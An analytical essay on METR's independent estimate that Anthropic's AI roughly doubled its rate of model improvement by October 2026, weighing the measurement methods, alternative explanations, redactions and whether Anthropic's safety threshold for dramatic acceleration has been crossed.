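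If Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the engineers still write 1.6 times as much themselves as they did then. Yet Anthropic describes them as directing and reviewing Claude's work instead of typing. Engineers would be writing less than in 2024 only if Claude's share were above 87.5%, which it may well be, since Anthropic says only "over 80%".

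The R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring who does the research, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It is also a poor basis for forecasts so far. Claude's share would reach 100% in early 2028 if it kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, but by mid-November 2026 if it kept multiplying at the same rate. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data and estimated that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The blogger thezvi quotes this estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Todd's date also depends on the choice of curve, and the last tasks to be automated are probably the hardest.

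OpenAI's task records suggest that its AI is less capable than the name "intern" implies. The name suggests a system that can work alone for days. OpenAI has published how often its AI succeeds at real internal tasks of different lengths. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adjusts these figures for ambiguous or impossible tasks and concludes that the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. A similar chart from Google DeepMind gives about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer.

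Part of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in a particular field might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for that would leave a three- to fourfold gap. An 80% success rate is also a demanding standard. OpenAI's two claims are compatible because a system could complete some multi-day tasks with help and still fail one in five quarter-hour tasks.

### From more code to faster progress

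Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research Anthropic gets from eight times as much code. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025. Under that assumption, a researcher's total output more than doubles in all his economic models. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

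A simple formula shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose that research output equals the amount of code raised to some power, multiplied by a constant representing everything else. If the power is a third, eight times as much code doubles output. If it is a fifth, output rises only 1.5-fold. If AI also uses two lines where a person would use one, the eightfold increase is equivalent to a fourfold one, and with a power of a third output rises 1.6-fold. Kwa's conclusion is plausible, but it depends on the quality of the code, which the line count doesn't measure.

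Some AI companies ask staff directly how much AI raises their productivity, but it isn't clear what the answers mean. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. Taken literally, the figure means that AI assistance helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and writing. The author thinks this is very unlikely. Staff may instead be thinking of the tasks on which AI helps most, or counting work they wouldn't have bothered to do without it.

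Staff also still have to wait for experiments and training runs, so the models' own rate of improvement is a more informative measure.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff also interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times.

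The data covered benchmark scores, training compute, the efficiency of algorithms, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. Some of it concerned models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. METR relied on Anthropic's test results for these models, along with sample tasks and graded answers. It did not ask for or receive access to try the models itself.

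Most of the METR team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3. They also thought AI caused most of the acceleration.

METR had not expected this. It explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising, since diminishing returns and the dependence on compute should make it hard to achieve, according to the German translation of its summary in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, according to thezvi. A finding that goes against the investigators' expectations is somewhat more credible, because they are less likely to have gone looking for it.

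### How METR estimated the rate

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer wording of the finding, that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in a year as in the previous two.

Such a comparison needs consistent dates. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) highlights one that Anthropic supplied, the day most of its employees got access to a model. Suppose two models are 12 points apart and reached employees a year apart. Dating the older one by its public release two months later shrinks the gap to ten months and makes progress look 20% faster than it was. Using the internal date for every model avoids this error.

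METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the factor of 1.9. According to Brinsa, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the method of turning benchmark results into a scale. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

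The same test results can show progress slowing down or speeding up, depending on how many of the tasks are easy and how many are hard. For example, one model might raise the share of tasks solved from 50% to 60%, and a later one from 90% to 95%. If the tasks are spread evenly from easy to hard, the second gain in ability is half the size of the first. If most tasks are of middling difficulty and very hard ones are rare, a model must improve a lot to solve the last few. Under a common bell-shaped assumption (the logistic distribution), the second gain is nearly twice the first.

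This problem is worst when models solve nearly everything, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Two weeks later, METR also published its evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper's full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

METR's estimate also depends on which models it includes, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration would be a measurement error.

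Anthropic's own estimates had been rising before METR reported. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which the company publishes with a new model, put the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more, as thezvi reports. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says that its figure of 1.9 is higher because it added data from newer, unreleased models. These figures are successive estimates of a change in trend, and the later ones included more models from after the change. They therefore don't show that the rate rose from 1.5 to 1.9 within a few weeks.

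The baseline may also have been too low, since Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, as METR acknowledges. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% faster than the one METR measured, a factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training runs got larger, but index scores rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, so larger runs would make scores rise faster only if compute began to multiply faster. METR saw the training compute figures and ruled this out.

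This is a good but incomplete answer to critics who point out how much Anthropic spends, because research also uses compute for experiments and for running AI assistants. Naam reports that Garicano and Imas attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, and leave open how much came from AI. METR could be right about training compute and still underestimate what the rest of the spending achieved.

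Staff gave METR different explanations for the speed-up. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

METR guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The 80% applies to the end of the period, while the factor of 1.9 is an average over the whole year, so it would be a mistake to combine them and say that AI produced four-fifths of the extra progress since October 2025.

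In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because gains in individual productivity don't necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount.

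However, staff could do 12 times as much work while research progressed only about twice as fast. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a 12-fold increase in staff work with the same compute would raise research input only 1.85-fold. Many other combinations would give the same result, including a much smaller gain for staff with a higher elasticity. METR described the interviews and surveys as consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but consistency is a fairly low standard.

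### A late arrival at the same speed-up

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), starting from Epoch's index of public models. The frontier on that index, meaning the best score any company has reached so far, began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. Companies introduced reasoning models at that time, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. The rate has been roughly steady since then.

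The 2024 change came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's public models show a similar doubling, but only from late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests this may be the same speed-up from large-scale reasoning training, reaching Anthropic a year later. AI agents in 2024 were too weak for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's acceleration. If AI assistance had caused a new acceleration in late 2025, one might expect the frontier to have sped up twice, but each company seems to have sped up only once.

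Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support. In April Epoch fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models.

One company's progress can accelerate while the frontier advances at a steady pace. Suppose the leader scores 150 and gains 14 points a year, while a rival at 140 gains 26. For the first ten months the rival is catching up, and the frontier rises at the leader's pace. The rival's faster progress would appear in the public record only after that, and only if it released its best models. Epoch's index therefore can't rule out METR's estimate of the rate. But the index does make a cause other than AI more likely, because catching up is often easier than leading.

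METR had access to data that nostalgebraist lacks, including Anthropic's records of reinforcement learning, the kind of training used for reasoning. METR also thinks other causes were important in late 2025, so part of his explanation could still be right. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If Anthropic was mainly late to reasoning training, its progress should settle at the new rate, as OpenAI's did. If AI assistance is now the main cause, progress should keep speeding up as the assistants improve, and other companies that use equally good assistants should speed up a second time.

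The data might also reflect a single jump rather than a faster pace. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best models had gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, but Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only about one point above it. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate would add about 12 extra points in a year, and the jump alone would account for nearly half of them. If the jump came from making the model larger, Anthropic might not be able to repeat it every year.

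METR argues that a lasting change is more plausible than a jump alone because the newer unreleased models continued to improve. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace fits quite well. This seems a reasonable reading of so few points. It would mean that progress did accelerate, but by less than METR's headline figure.

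The evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic is fairly good, because the acceleration appears in the public scores as well as the private ones. The evidence that AI caused most of it is much weaker, and depends largely on METR's judgement of material that nobody else outside the company has seen.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had submitted about 100 pages. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Economists would need this information to calculate the strength of the loop.

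METR could at least say where a redaction affected its conclusions. It also warns that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Publishing the evidence might not settle the argument, but it would let other people compare METR's interpretation with their own.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a real danger if the methods work, but the same reasoning would justify hiding almost any evidence about the causes of an acceleration when governments most need it.

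Anthropic's financial incentives are mixed. When METR published, the company was planning to go public later that month in what could be the largest share offering ever. Investors might welcome evidence that its models were improving twice as fast but be less pleased by a discussion of losing control of them. Anthropic chose the data it gave METR and refused a few requests. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

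METR has some ties to the company too. It is funded by donations and took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also notes that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. To its credit, METR disclosed all this itself, and its record suggests that it is willing to annoy the company.

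In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and cited its own earlier work on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it, which is roughly what METR believes it found at Anthropic six months later.

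### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Naam describes as the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

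The private version was less definite. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but also considered it "plausible" that the company was already past two. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". That is hard to dispute, because no measurement of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

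METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' assessment, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Anthropic had not declared that threshold crossed when METR published the review. McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" on where the company stood against its policy, and later in November Naam still described Anthropic as expecting to reach a doubling soon.

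The answer depends partly on whether Anthropic's total rate of progress has to double or AI alone has to double it. METR's central estimate is at the threshold for total progress but falls short for AI alone, which on the earlier calculation multiplied the pace by only about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 for AI alone if the total acceleration was 1.3-fold and 2.1 if it was threefold, so METR's uncertainty about AI's contribution runs from well below the threshold to just above it.

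### Why a doubled rate is not yet a self-sustaining loop

METR measured Anthropic while the company was adding staff and chips. A self-sustaining loop would not depend on such additions, and nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of the company's speed would remain without them.

Faster progress also makes the loop harder to sustain, because a company reaches the more difficult problems sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimated that keeping a steady pace takes about 15% more research effort for each index point gained. If a point on Anthropic's index is worth about the same as one on Epoch's, and better algorithms supply all the gains, research effort would have to grow nearly sevenfold every year to sustain the old rate of 13.6 points a year. To sustain 26 points a year, it would have to grow about 38-fold a year.

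The economists estimate that better AI adds about 9% per point, which compounds to roughly ninefold over 26 points. New staff, chips and money would therefore have to supply another fourfold increase every year to prevent a slowdown. The requirement is lower if growth in training compute supplies some of the points directly. METR may have seen evidence about the true gain per point in Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but those estimates are redacted.

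People also still do essential parts of the work. METR heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that it cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" and expected such contributions soon. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes AI will move from assistance to autonomy as smoothly as its benchmark scores have risen, but the remaining tasks are those AI has so far done worst, such as judging which results matter.

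METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, compute, experiments or data would stop further progress within the next 12 months, and considers even faster acceleration a significant risk. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information.
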